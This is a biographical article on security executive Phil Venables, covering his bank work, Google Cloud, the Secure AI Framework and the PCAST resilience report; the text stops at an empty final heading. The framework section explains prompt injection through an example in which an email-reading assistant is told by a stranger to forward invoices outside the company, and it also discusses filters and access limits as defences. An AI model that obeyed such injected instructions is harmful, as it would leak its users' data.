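# Phil Venables: his career from Goldman Sachs to Google Cloud, PCAST and AI security

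## Education, early bank posts and twenty years at Goldman Sachs

Phil Venables is a British-born computer scientist who has run information security at large companies for most of his career. He spent twenty years at Goldman Sachs and then became the first security chief of Google Cloud. He now works as an investor and adviser, and Aspen Digital lists him as a venture partner at Ballistic Ventures, a firm that funds cybersecurity startups.

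His usual title has been chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's information and computer systems. In a bank, that work falls under operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people, systems or outside events. Banks distinguish this from market risk, the risk that prices move against what the bank holds, and credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not repay. For example, a bank holding bonds has a market loss if their prices fall, and an operational loss if its trading system crashes and it cannot sell them in time. Banks take on market and credit risk deliberately to earn a return, but operational risk brings no such return.

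### From control systems to banks

Venables took a degree in computer science at the University of York and a master's in computation and cryptography at the Queen's College, Oxford, according to *Phil Venables*, a profile by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit on whose board he sat. He began as a software engineer. In *Google Cloud CISO* (2025), an interview for the security newsletter tl;dr sec, he recalled building industrial control software, which runs plant and machinery, before he "stumbled into" bank security by writing cryptographic software for high-value payment systems. In 1995 he put a traditional bank, which he did not name, on the internet, making it one of the first to go online.

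Venables then became information security manager at Barclays, and later CISO at Standard Chartered and at Deutsche Bank, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud Hires Goldman Sachs Man as First CISO*. CIS instead lists his Standard Chartered job as global head of technology risk management. Venables told tl;dr sec that he had been a CISO at four companies. Deutsche Bank, Goldman and Google account for three, so Standard Chartered must be the fourth.

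### The Goldman posts

According to CIS, he joined Goldman in London in 2000 as a vice president, moved to New York in 2001 and became a managing director in 2003. He was the firm's first CISO. In that role he oversaw information security, technology risk, technology governance and business continuity (keeping the firm working through a disruption), according to a biography the US National Academies issued for *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, a workshop he helped to plan.

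Accounts differ on how long Venables was Goldman's CISO. He told the US Senate's banking committee in May 2018 that he held the post for his first 16 years at the firm (*Testimony of Phil Venables*), while CIS and Aspen Digital both say 17 years. He was still CISO in May 2016, and Goldman had moved him to its Risk Division by the time it announced an award he won for 2017, so the difference may just be rounding.

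Goldman also made him a partner. Its *Amendment No. 96 to Schedule 13D* (2018), a securities filing, lists Philip J. Venables among the firm's current and former participating managing directors. That is the formal name for Goldman's partners, according to Financial Planning's *Goldman Sachs Names 70 Partners, Fewest as Public Company*. The filing does not give the date of his promotion.

In the Risk Division he led operational risk management and analysis, and by May 2018 he was chief operational risk officer. The role was broader than his previous one, since security failures are only one source of operational loss. He became a senior adviser in 2019 and served as a director of Goldman Sachs Bank USA. He also worked as an operating partner in the private equity business. Infosecurity Magazine described that move as recent when he left for Google.

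In 2020 Venables briefly returned to his original role as Goldman's CISO. Andy Ozment, who held the post, left for Capital One in May, and Venables filled in until a permanent replacement arrived from Morgan Stanley in October (Banking Dive, 2020). By December Venables was at Google Cloud.

### Sheltered Harbor and the sector's shared defences

Much of his work at Goldman was for the banking sector as a whole. The best documented example is Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme for when a bank loses its records of what its customers own.

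An attacker who can destroy a bank's live records may also be able to reach its backups, leaving the bank nothing to rebuild from. The US financial industry created the Sheltered Harbor standard in 2015, according to Dell Technologies, which sells equipment for it. Venables told the senators that the idea came out of sector-wide drills.

According to Cohesity, another supplier, the institution copies its critical customer account data into a standard format each night and stores the copy in an encrypted vault. The vault has no connection to the rest of the institution's infrastructure, and nobody can alter its contents. The institution can run the vault itself or pay a service provider to do so.

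Each participant also chooses a restoration platform in advance, according to the American Bankers Association. If a bank has to activate its plan, the platform recovers the data from the vault and gives customers access to their money while the bank works to restore its own systems. Independent auditors check the safeguards before an institution receives its certificate. Banks, credit unions, brokerages and asset managers of any size can join.

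The designers limited the scheme to two services, letting customers see their balances and letting them get cash, according to WWT, a technology services company. The arrangement lasts only until the bank recovers or, at worst, goes through resolution, the official process for dealing with a failed bank. Because the vault holds one standard set of data, the designers did not have to protect every bank's own applications, and a common platform could serve all the banks. Everything else a bank does has to wait, and a nightly copy misses any changes made since the previous night.

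Even a stopgap may be worth building, because full recovery can take weeks. Speaking about recovery in general, Venables told tl;dr sec in 2025 that he had seen organisations with excellent backups take three weeks to bring their systems back because the data could not move quickly enough from storage to the machines that needed it. Few bank customers could go that long without cash. Cohesity promises essential services "within hours", but that is a supplier's description of the design, not a measured recovery time.

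Venables co-chaired the Sheltered Harbor board with Jim Rosenthal, a former chief operating officer of Morgan Stanley. Goldman Sachs called Venables "instrumental in the formation" of the organisation, which he worked on with Rosenthal and other industry peers. The two shared the 2017 Critical Infrastructure Protection award from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC).

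Financial firms use FS-ISAC to warn one another about threats. If one bank reports how an attacker got in, the others can close the same gap before the attacker tries them. The Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FS-ARC) has a narrower membership. Venables described it to the Senate as a way to connect the systemically important institutions, those whose failure could bring down others.

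In 2016 Venables argued that firms should share anonymised data on actual incidents and the weaknesses behind them, as well as information about threats. He wanted the government to declassify more material instead of just issuing more security clearances. Two years later he asked for metrics on the flow, value and timeliness of the information that the government and the banks shared with each other.

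The White House goes further in its biography of Venables as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, calling him a co-founder of FS-ISAC, FS-ARC, Sheltered Harbor and CIS. Goldman's account more or less supports this for Sheltered Harbor, as a group effort. The support is weaker for CIS, whose own profile lists him as a board member and doesn't mention a founding role. The White House dates his time on that board from 2014 to 2020. Venables praised FS-ISAC and FS-ARC before the Senate as achievements of the sector, but claimed no personal part in starting either. This doesn't disprove the biography, but "co-founder" is best supported for Sheltered Harbor.

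### The argument he took to Washington

Venables gave his Senate testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2018), on 24 May 2018 at a hearing on cybersecurity risks to the financial industry. He had made much of the same case two years earlier, often in the same words, to the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, which President Obama set up in February 2016 to draft an agenda for the next five to ten years. Venables was a witness, not a member of the commission. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2016) place him on the finance panel at New York University on 16 May 2016, where he took questions from the commissioners and said he was speaking for himself, not for Goldman.

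On both occasions he warned that attacks are not the only danger to computer systems, but his emphasis changed. In his written statement in the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity's *Panelist Statements* (2016), he still ranked cybersecurity as the main concern. In 2018 he told the senators that software errors, misconfiguration and outages "can also cause as much impact as cybersecurity events". By then he was responsible for operational risk as a whole, which may explain the change, because in that role the cause of a failure matters less than whether the bank can keep operating.

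His best-known line from these statements is "we need secure products, not just security products". Companies buy security products, such as scanners and firewalls, to guard their other software. Venables wanted that other software to come with its own protections. He told the commission that controls engineers add late in the design are often ineffective and uneconomic. He made the same argument about staff, saying "we need more security-minded people, not just more security people". He backed a national programme to put security training into all academic and professional education, and he thought better tools could make existing specialists more productive.

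The commission's chairman, Tom Donilon, asked him how to get companies to build such products. Venables suggested publishing standards for products and, for devices that could hurt someone, treating them as safety standards. Donilon took this to mean telling consumers which products had passed. Marc Gordon of American Express pointed out that cybersecurity had no equivalent of a testing laboratory that could establish whether a product met the standard. The minutes record no reply from Venables. This is a serious gap in the proposal, since a buyer who cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one has little reason to pay more for the secure one.

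His third theme was to "design for defensibility". He wanted organisations to choose designs that were easier to defend and could withstand an attack and keep working. In 2016 he said this would involve replacing complicated old systems with simpler ones and dividing networks into enclaves, so that one break-in does not open up everything else. He thought a few things might be so critical that they should stay isolated altogether. But he was less enthusiastic when a commissioner asked about running parts of critical infrastructure as people did before the internet, and answered that things will always need to be connected. In 2018 he added a concern about supply chains, where too many firms may depend on one service or region.

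He also wanted regulators at home and abroad to align their rules, and for this he favoured the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. Gordon also admired the framework but told the commission that small and medium-sized businesses found it hard to apply.

### One switch, eighteen months

Venables gave tl;dr sec an example of why organisations don't simplify their systems even when everyone agrees that they should. It came from an employer he did not name, more than a decade earlier. The company had to change the encryption in a directory server, a system that other programs consult to find out who a user is. As he remembered it, the change was from Triple DES, an ageing encryption method, to its successor AES. On the server itself, the change was quick and simple.

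But other authentication systems relied on that server, and they needed upgrades before they could work with the new setting. Then the network file software needed upgrading, which forced upgrades to a database and then to a string of applications. The work took 18 months, and the staff worked on every system in the company.

The story is one man's recollection, but the problem it describes is familiar. Venables used it to distinguish securing a system from securing a system along with everything that depends on it. Enough experts can do the first against any reasonable adversary, he said, but companies struggle with the second. He applied the same reasoning to the flaws in Struts, a widely used software framework for web applications. Critics blamed companies that suffered break-ins through Struts for ignoring a known problem. Venables thought some of them knew about the fix but were having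 trouble rewriting their applications to work with it.

This also makes "design for defensibility" harder to follow than it sounds. A company that needs 18 months of upgrades before every switch has to untangle its dependencies before it can adopt a better design, and it keeps running the old system in the meantime.

### The National Academies and AI

Venables's public record on AI goes back at least to his last years at Goldman. He had served on the committee behind the National Academies' *Foundational Cybersecurity Research* (2017), and then joined the planning committee for the workshop on AI and cybersecurity held on 12 and 13 March 2019. The discussion there was mostly about machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by people.

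According to the National Academies' record of the closing discussion, Venables said that many machine-learning products did not work well, and that some were only features that belonged inside another product. His complaint about security products was similar. He also said that companies were wasting their data scientists on chores such as labelling data, and that much of the work did not need a PhD. He saw neglected uses for machine learning in dull areas such as auditing and the analysis of incident reports.

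The participants disagreed most about explainability, meaning whether a person can understand why a model gave the answer it did. Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech wanted it badly because he saw no way to reason about a model's accuracy or robustness without it. Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain thought security people made too much of it, and pointed out that humans' intuitive explanations of their own decisions often turn out to be wrong. Venables said the word meant different things to different people and asked for a shared taxonomy. He preferred to treat explainability as one part of a larger goal he called model assurance, which meant having good grounds for confidence in a model.

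He also distinguished micro controls, which are individual defensive techniques, from macro controls, which are patterns in the surrounding environment that limit the "blast radius" when a system comes under attack and something goes wrong. Macro controls follow the same idea as the enclaves he had recommended in 2016. They appeal to anyone deploying a model that nobody can fully explain, because they limit what the model can reach whether or not anyone understands its reasoning.

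His most concrete proposal was that vendors state in advance what their product contains and why a buyer should trust it, "almost like an AI/ML bill of materials". Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike had complained that many products claimed to use machine learning but did not use it in any substantial way. Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa liked the idea of required disclosures, perhaps including the underlying data, but warned that the software industry had a long history of poor product evaluation and that its existing certification schemes had many pitfalls. Gordon had raised much the same problem with Venables's secure products three years earlier.

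## First CISO of Google Cloud, 2020 to 2025

Venables joined Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, in December 2020. It was then third in its market, with a 7% share against 32% for Amazon and 19% for Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Alibaba was just behind at 6%. Cybersecurity Dive reported that fears about security had slowed the move to the cloud, and saw his appointment as part of Google's effort to catch up. His two decades at a bank made him well placed to reassure customers.

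Venables (2021), in *Introducing Cloud CISO perspectives*, recalled that "a major breach impacting the software supply chain" had rattled the industry as he took up the job. He presumably meant the attack on SolarWinds, which came to light in December 2020. The attackers hid malicious code in routine updates to the company's network management software, and customers installed the updates because they trusted the supplier.

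A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, would not have exposed that trick, because the attackers tampered with the software while SolarWinds was building it. Google helped launch Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for this problem that covers how developers build a program and protect it along the way. On FS-ISAC's podcast in October 2023, Venables argued that buyers need to know both what is in their software and how the supplier built it.

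### Three jobs and a newsletter

In 2024 Venables told The Stack that he had three roles. He was CISO for Google Cloud, Workspace (Google's email and office software) and the AI businesses, a role that also covered compliance, privacy and risk. He ran the field CISO team, which advised the security chiefs of Google's customers. He also ran security engineering for the technical infrastructure beneath Cloud and all of Google's other services.

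So he was responsible for more than his title suggests. The engineering job probably helped him most in getting things done, because a CISO without engineers has to persuade another department to make each change.

His best-known work for customers was *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter he started in April 2021. By 2025 it came out twice a month, often with a short introduction from him and a main article by a colleague. It mixed general advice with marketing. One issue, for example, was mostly a list of 27 Google security announcements (Venables, Ramamoorthy and Bailey, 2025).

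Venables also kept up his ties to the banks, now as a supplier. By October 2023 Google Cloud had joined FS-ISAC's programme for critical providers. This put him in a slightly awkward position, because he had warned the Senate in 2018 about too many firms depending on one service. His first newsletter recommended a Google-supported paper on how regulated companies could reduce that risk by using several cloud providers. The advice was reasonable, but it also suited Google, which was third in the cloud market, because a bank that relies entirely on Amazon can only spread its risk by buying from another provider.

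He also had a more optimistic view of concentration. Infosecurity Magazine quoted him comparing the cloud to "a digital immune system", in which the provider detects a problem and then helps all its customers defend themselves. However, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that trouble at a provider is likely to reach all its customers.

### Shared responsibility and shared fate

Cloud providers usually divide security with their customers under a "shared responsibility" model. The provider protects the buildings, machines and software that run the service, while the customer looks after its own data, user accounts and settings. If a customer leaves a database open to the internet and someone copies it, the mistake is the customer's because the provider's systems worked as designed.

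Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2020 that customers and providers were still confused about the division, though it is fairly clear in principle. It also makes customers responsible for the settings, where mistakes are easy to make, even though they know the platform less well than the provider does.

Google's alternative is "shared fate", which Venables listed in his first newsletter as one of three pillars of the company's plans for a trusted cloud. Google Cloud describes it as a continuous partnership that goes beyond shared responsibility. The customer still has duties, such as choosing a suitable AI model and governing how staff use it, while the provider secures the platform and offers security features and guidance. The provider is also supposed to help the customer do its part well.

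The insurance scheme Google announced in early 2021 is a concrete example of this partnership. Two insurers offered specialised cover to Google Cloud customers who followed certain security practices and used the platform to document their security automatically. The scheme gives customers a financial reason to choose safe settings and provides insurers with data directly from customers' systems. In April 2025 Google added Beazley and Chubb, which were to offer discounts based on how secure a customer's cloud set-up was.

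The name slightly overstates what this does. Insurers pay when an insured customer suffers a loss. Google's own stake is mainly commercial, since customers may leave after a break-in.

### Shipping with the safeties on

Venables told tl;dr sec in 2025 that Google Cloud wanted every product to be secure by default, meaning that its protections are on unless the customer turns them off. He thought Google did this well but not perfectly.

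His main example was a set of changes from 2024 to organisation policies, the rules that apply across everything a customer runs on Google Cloud. More products now came with all their security features enabled. Some of these were breaking changes, which could stop a customer's existing systems from working. For example, a new rule forbidding public access to stored files would protect a company that had exposed its files by accident, but it would also break a website that loads its pictures from public storage.

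Google therefore released the changes in phases. A phased release lets the provider see what breaks for a few customers and fix it, or warn the others, before going further. This matters more for a cloud provider than for most software companies because one bad default can disrupt thousands of businesses at once.

Venables recalled in an interview that "something crazy, like 99.5%" of customers kept the controls on, but he did not say which customers he was counting. An existing customer has good reason to switch a control off if their website has just gone down, while a new customer with nothing to break keeps the default by doing nothing. If the 99.5% were mostly new customers, we can infer little from the figure about how disruptive the changes were.

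Still, the figure is encouraging if it is roughly right, because a customer who keeps a protection out of inertia is as safe as one who studied and approved it. This also partly answers Marc Gordon's objection at the 2016 commission, since customers can benefit from a good default without judging the product's settings, although they must still trust the provider's choice.

In 2021 Google introduced a tool that looked for administrators' accounts without strong authentication and prompted their users to use their phones as a second proof of identity. By 2025 it required multifactor authentication for administrative work. Some of Venables's colleagues had expected complaints, but he said customers mostly welcomed the requirement and wanted technology companies to be "a lot more opinionated" about the right level of control.

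### The Secure AI Framework

On 8 June 2023 Google published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of principles for protecting AI systems. Venables and Royal Hansen, another Google security executive, wrote the launch post, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework* (2023). The post listed several threats specific to AI: stealing a model, poisoning its training data, extracting confidential information from that data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model malicious instructions.

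The framework has six elements:

1. Extend existing security protections to AI systems, and build up staff expertise as the threats change.
2. Include AI in detection and response, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of a generative model.
3. Automate defences, since attackers will probably use AI to operate at a larger scale.
4. Apply the same controls across the organisation's platforms, so that each AI application gets the best protection available.
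5. Keep testing and adjusting the controls. This includes learning from incidents and running red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack the system.
6. Assess the risk of the whole business process around the model, including where its data came from and how it behaves in use.

Prompt injection is an example of how this might work. Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads incoming email, and a stranger sends a message telling it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The model may follow the stranger's instructions as if its user had typed them. Google compared this to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input field, such as one on a web form. It suggested adapting an older remedy, input sanitisation, which means cleaning or rejecting suspicious text before the system processes it.

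The comparison is imperfect because programmers can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command, while a language model takes in both as a single stream of text. An attacker can also phrase the same request in endless ways. A filter will catch some of these and miss others, so a company also needs to monitor what the model does and restrict what it can reach. If the assistant cannot send email outside the company, the stranger's instruction fails even when the model follows it. Venables had recommended this kind of limit in 2019, calling it macro controls.

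Google later built a filter called Model Armor into Vertex AI, its service for building AI applications. Venables and colleagues reported that by April 2025 developers using Vertex AI could automatically send prompts and responses through the filter without changing their applications. This put the fourth element into practice, following the same logic as the default settings.

On FS-ISAC's podcast, Venables described the framework as a basic set of control principles that might not become "the" framework, because others existed, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. He hoped that partners would add more detailed recommendations and tools, and that companies would use it for AI from any supplier. In an interview for Computer Weekly's *Inside Google Cloud's secure AI framework*, he emphasised software lifecycle risk, data governance and operational risk, which had been his responsibility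 as Goldman's chief operational risk officer.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

Competitors have little reason to adopt a framework from one company. Google spent about a year assembling a wider group, which Adkins and Venables (2024) announced on 18 July 2024 in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. Heather Adkins was a vice president of security engineering at Google. The other founding members included Google's main rivals in cloud computing and AI, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with chip makers such as Nvidia and Intel. OASIS Open, an international standards body, hosts the coalition.

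CoSAI began with three areas of work. The first was the software supply chain for AI, including how to extend SLSA's records of origin to models so that a buyer can check how a supplier made a model and what happened to it afterwards. This is close to the "AI/ML bill of materials" that Venables proposed in 2019, but it adds the model's history to the list of its contents. The second was to write a framework to help defenders decide where to invest as AI changed both attack and defence. The third was to produce a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard for companies to assess their own AI products.

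According to a link in a later Google Cloud paper, Google donated its SAIF data to the coalition in September 2025. This gave part of Google's framework to a body that its rivals also belonged to. Google kept using SAIF itself, and in January 2026 *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Curry and Chuvakin, 2026) introduced new guidance on applying it with Google Cloud's products.

Aspen Digital credits Venables with having driven "many AI security initiatives" at Google. The launch posts show only that he was one of two executives who put their names to each project, not who designed the six elements or recruited the members. David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco co-chaired CoSAI's governing board at the launch, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Others Launch Coalition For Secure AI*.

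### How Google's security teams used AI

SAIF and CoSAI are mostly about securing AI. Venables was also responsible for teams that used AI for security, and he gave tl;dr sec several examples in spring 2025.

Malware analysis is the best documented example. People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, a Google service with a huge collection of malware. Google's models take the code apart to work out what it does, and Google uses the results to add detection rules to the security software it sells. Venables described an earlier version on FS-ISAC's podcast in 2023. In April 2025 Google announced a malware analysis agent that could write and run its own scripts to unscramble disguised code, and said selected customers would get a preview. The announcement confirms that Google was turning the technique into a product, but it includes no figures for how often the agent is right.

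Google's security incident response team also used a language model to write its reports. Over a long period, Google had people compare these with reports written by staff. Venables described the comparison as a quality check and said people preferred the AI's reports. That is a good sign, but readers can prefer a clearer report even if it gets a detail wrong, so the error rate matters too.

He also thought that AI had "probably" increased the coverage of Google's fuzz testing by over 30%. Fuzz testing means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashes, which can reveal security flaws. It requires a harness, a small piece of code that passes the input to the part of the program under test. Google used AI to write better harnesses, so the tests reached more code. Higher coverage gives the tests a chance to find more flaws, but the 30% doesn't measure how many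 they found. Venables gave this figure in conversation, as he did the preference for AI-written reports. Venables and Kiel (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, mentioned that Google had published research on a related use, finding previously unknown flaws in real software with language models.

Many of the uses were more modest. Analysts gave hackers' videos to NotebookLM, a Google tool that summarises uploaded material, and asked it to pick out any new techniques. A team at Mandiant, Google's threat intelligence business, used language models to compare the CVs of North Koreans who had applied for jobs at Western companies under false identities. Venables thought 20 or 30 such improvements together could matter more than a single breakthrough.

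Managers had not planned most of these. Google gave its staff the tools, watched what they came up with and spread the ideas that worked. Venables advised other companies to do the same on a controlled platform, so that employees would not paste internal data into chatbots they found online.

### Departure and successor

Venables announced on LinkedIn in early 2025 that he was leaving the post. After 30 years as a CISO, he wrote, it was time "to do something a bit different", though he would stay through the transition to a successor. He signed the newsletter as CISO on 18 February and by 17 April as strategic security adviser, although the byline at the top of the page kept his old title. So he changed roles between those dates, a little over four years after he joined. On 25 April Ballistic Ventures (2025) announced him as a venture partner and described him as Google Cloud's former CISO.

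He kept the advisory role at Google alongside the new job. That November, Cade and Homovich (2025) still described him in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as the company's strategic security adviser.

His successor, Chris Betz, is a former CISO of Amazon Web Services and Capital One who joined Google in 2025 as vice president of infrastructure security. Betz seems to have taken over the work well before he received the title. In his first interview as CISO, in July 2026, he said that he had already led the CISO team for a year and that the promotion was "simply a title change" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Cloud’s New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*). He was still CISO when Zorz interviewed him in late November (Zorz, 2026, *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*).

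## PCAST and the report on critical infrastructure, 2021 to 2025

While at Google, Venables also advised the White House. In September 2021, President Biden named him one of 30 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), according to the White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021). PCAST is a group of outside experts who write reports for the president.

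*Executive Order 14007* (2021) set up Biden's council as an advisory body with no power to make rules or fund its own proposals. The president could pass PCAST's recommendations to an agency or ignore them. The council could ask federal departments for information, and its members could receive security clearances for classified work. Members were unpaid apart from travel expenses, and the Department of Energy covered the council's costs.

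President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and set up a new council with his own order, *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. Venables's term had ended by then at the latest.

Venables was Google Cloud's CISO for the whole of that term. Biden's order contains no rules on conflicts of interest, but federal ethics law can cover outside advisers, so he may still have been subject to such rules.

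### Services that survive a failure

PCAST set up a working group on cyber-physical resilience in March 2023 (PCAST, 2023). In a cyber-physical system, computers control physical equipment, such as a power grid or a water plant. PCAST was worried about "brittleness", meaning that the digital and physical parts had become so tightly connected that a minor fault could have large and unpredictable effects.

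Venables led the group with Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The other nine members included Lisa Su, the head of the chip maker AMD, and Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. The group consulted almost 90 outside experts. The full council approved its report in January 2024, according to CyberScoop, and published it the next month as PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024).

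PCAST's central claim was that attacks and failures will happen however good the defences are, so essential services must keep running through them. It still wanted strong defences, but called the quest for absolute invulnerability "futile". If a water plant loses its computer controls or internet connection, for example, staff should be able to switch to spare sensors and manual controls to keep clean water flowing to people's homes.

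PCAST gave several examples of systems that lacked this kind of fallback. In 2021 a ransomware attack hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline. The pipeline still worked, but the operators did not understand how its digital and physical parts affected each other, and they stopped the flow along 5,500 miles of pipe for four days. In January 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration's system for sending safety notices to pilots failed. The failure delayed about 9,000 flights because pilots could not take off without the notices and had no other way to get them.

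PCAST argued that the usual response to such a failure, strengthening the part that broke, can make things worse because people then trust that part more and connect more systems to it. The next time it fails, more systems fail with it.

### The four sets of recommendations

The first set was about minimum levels of service. PCAST wanted each sector to set limits on disruption, such as no more than 50,000 people going without water for more than seven days. Organisations would then test whether they could meet the limits, including by running for at least 24 hours without the internet.

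Venables explained the idea in *Fortifying Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a panel discussion at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. He said that in a financial crisis, payments, payroll and credit cards have to come back quickly, but mortgages and share listings can wait. Sheltered Harbor had applied the same reasoning to individual banks.

PCAST also called for "radical transparency" about the results, but its proposal was much milder. Organisations would report voluntarily, and the public would learn who had reported and how the sector was doing overall. PCAST's model was the Toxics Release Inventory, under which US factories must publish their emissions every year. Because that scheme is compulsory and anyone can look up a particular plant, its success is weak evidence that voluntary, mostly confidential reporting would work. PCAST seems to have seen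 the problem, since it also wanted the government to seek a law on fuller disclosure.

In the second set, PCAST called for a national research plan and for all engineers to learn about cyber-physical risk. Venables told the FDD audience that the training proposal was one of his favourites. He wanted the civil engineer who signs off a water plant to think about its computers too. He had made a similar case in 2016, when he called for more security-minded people.

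The third set was about the government itself. The US divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a federal agency that manages its risks. PCAST found that some of these agencies lacked the staff or legal powers to do so. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency introduced cybersecurity rules for water systems in March 2023 but withdrew them that October, after three state attorneys general sued. PCAST also wanted to give the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studies major incidents, full-time investigators and the power to demand evidence.

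The last set of recommendations was aimed at company leaders. PCAST wanted chief executives or board members to sit on a committee for each sector, and closer attention to any supplier that provides more than 20% of a sector's services. It rejected calls for a federal backstop for cyber insurance, because companies might invest less in their own resilience if taxpayers covered the worst losses.

PCAST did not estimate what this would cost. It expected the government's share to be small, and said only that companies would pay more, depending on how well prepared they already were.

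Google had an interest in some of these proposals. PCAST wanted software suppliers to disclose how far they complied with SLSA, the supply-chain framework that Google had helped launch. But the extra attention to dominant suppliers would fall on large cloud companies, including Google and Horvitz's employer, Microsoft. Readers had good reason to keep both men's employers in mind, although the report did not simply favor Google.

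### A map of the country's weak points

The most novel proposal was a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory, a classified map of the country's infrastructure showing which systems depend on which others. Officials could use it to find single points of failure and whole sectors that rely on one product or supplier.

PCAST gave the job to the National Risk Management Center, part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. The centre would build the map with private companies and an outside research body, such as a national laboratory.

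Venables described the Observatory to the FDD audience as a kind of "digital twin", a working model that people can query. He gave the example of Log4j, widely used software in which researchers found a serious flaw in 2021. Much of the response was organisations writing to ask one another whether they were safe. With the Observatory, officials could instead look up who was exposed.

Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, gave the same audience a better example, from a different project. Her agency had a list of fewer than 500 organisations whose failure could do serious national damage. Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the US health system, was not on it when attackers disrupted the company in early 2024. CISA had also divided health care into 134 smaller functions, including payments. But Easterly said that listing the companies behind every such function could push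 the total into the thousands, and a list that long is not much help in setting priorities. A map can hold that much detail and still let officials search for the worst weaknesses.

Venables acknowledged that such a map would be a very attractive target for spies, and suggested two ways to protect it. The government could classify the map, as PCAST had recommended, or it could use multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. The second option would avoid putting all the raw data in one place, but the results would be just as sensitive, because attackers would want a list of the country's worst single points of failure.

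PCAST's stronger argument is that America's adversaries already understand its infrastructure better than America does. If so, going without a map protects very little. Venables said that the working group had suspected this and that dozens of interviews confirmed it. PCAST published no evidence for it, perhaps because the evidence is secret. Even if a hostile state has such a map, most criminals do not, so a leaked map could still do harm.

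### Leading indicators

Most security statistics are lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, such as breaches. A leading indicator measures the conditions that produce security, such as how fast an organisation can rebuild its systems. Venables compared this to manufacturing, where factories count defective products but spend most of their effort checking materials and maintaining machines.

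PCAST proposed ten candidates:

| Indicator | What an organisation would measure |
|---|---|
| Hard-restart recovery time | How long it takes to rebuild a system from nothing |
| Cyber-physical modularity | How far the effects of a single failure spread, on average |
| Internet denial | How well services run without the internet |
| Manual operation | How much staff can run by hand, and how often they practise |
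| Control pressure index | How much depends on any one safeguard |
| Software reproducibility | How much of its software it can reliably rebuild |
| Preventive maintenance | What share of running costs goes on upkeep |
| Inventory completeness | How much of its technology and supply chain it has on record |
| Stress testing | How many systems have faced a severe simulated attack |
| Common-mode failures | Which suppliers could bring down a whole sector |

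The first of these is much harder to measure than it looks. Venables told tl;dr sec that organisations often test their backups by restoring a single file. After a destructive attack they may have to restore everything onto blank machines, and some then discover they have no copy of the backup software or of the index they need to find anything in the backups.

Venables had also seen organisations whose login system needed DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses, to restart, but which had to log in before they could restore DNS. Nobody notices this loop while both systems are running, but after a total shutdown neither can start without the other. Someone then has to break the loop, for example with an emergency account that works without the login system, and it is much better to discover this in a drill.

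Then there is the time it takes to move the data.

Suppose a company has to copy back 2 petabytes of data, or 16 million gigabits, over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second. The copy would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, even if the link ran at full speed the whole time. Ten such links would cut this to less than two days, as long as the machines at each end could keep up.

Rebuild time is a leading indicator because a company can work it out before anyone attacks. To shorten it, the company has to improve its inventory, its backups and the way it builds software, and Venables argued that these improvements make a business more efficient anyway. He also said that very few organisations know their rebuild time.

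He overstated the case when he told the FDD audience that organisations that get such measures right "can't help but have the good outcomes". PCAST said only that it believed good practice would lead to good outcomes, and offered no data comparing organisations that score well with those that score badly. A fast rebuild also can't undo some harms. A hospital that can restore its systems in a day is still in trouble if a thief has copied its patients' records.

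### What came of the report

The first official reactions were warm. Easterly called the indicators her favourite part of the report and said she had worked on similar measures at Morgan Stanley. Harry Coker, the National Cyber Director, said he liked all four sets of recommendations and had thought most about strengthening the sector agencies. But this was a friendly audience, since the working group had consulted both Easterly and the panel's moderator, and one of its members worked for FDD.

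It is hard to say how much of PCAST's advice the government adopted, partly because PCAST often asked agencies to extend work they had already begun. Easterly said her agency's risk centre had been building much of what the Observatory would contain. In April 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that confirmed CISA as the national coordinator for critical infrastructure and called for a list of systemically important organisations. Both steps fit the advice, but officials had begun drafting the memorandum before the report came out.

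The research plan also had some follow-up. NITRD (2024), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published the responses to a request for public comment on cyber-physical resilience. At least one response cited PCAST's report with approval.

PCAST had wanted to strengthen the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Biden's council ended the same month, so its members could no longer argue for their recommendations from inside the White House. By late 2026, it was still unclear whether the Observatory would ever exist as PCAST imagined it, or whether any agency would make the ten indicators a national standard.

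Companies can use the indicators without waiting for the government, and Google encouraged its customers to do so. In an October 2024 issue, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* suggested a first step for each indicator. For rebuild time, it suggested listing all the hardware, software and settings needed for a restart. Venables introduced the issue but did not mention that he had co-led the report.

### PCAST's work on AI

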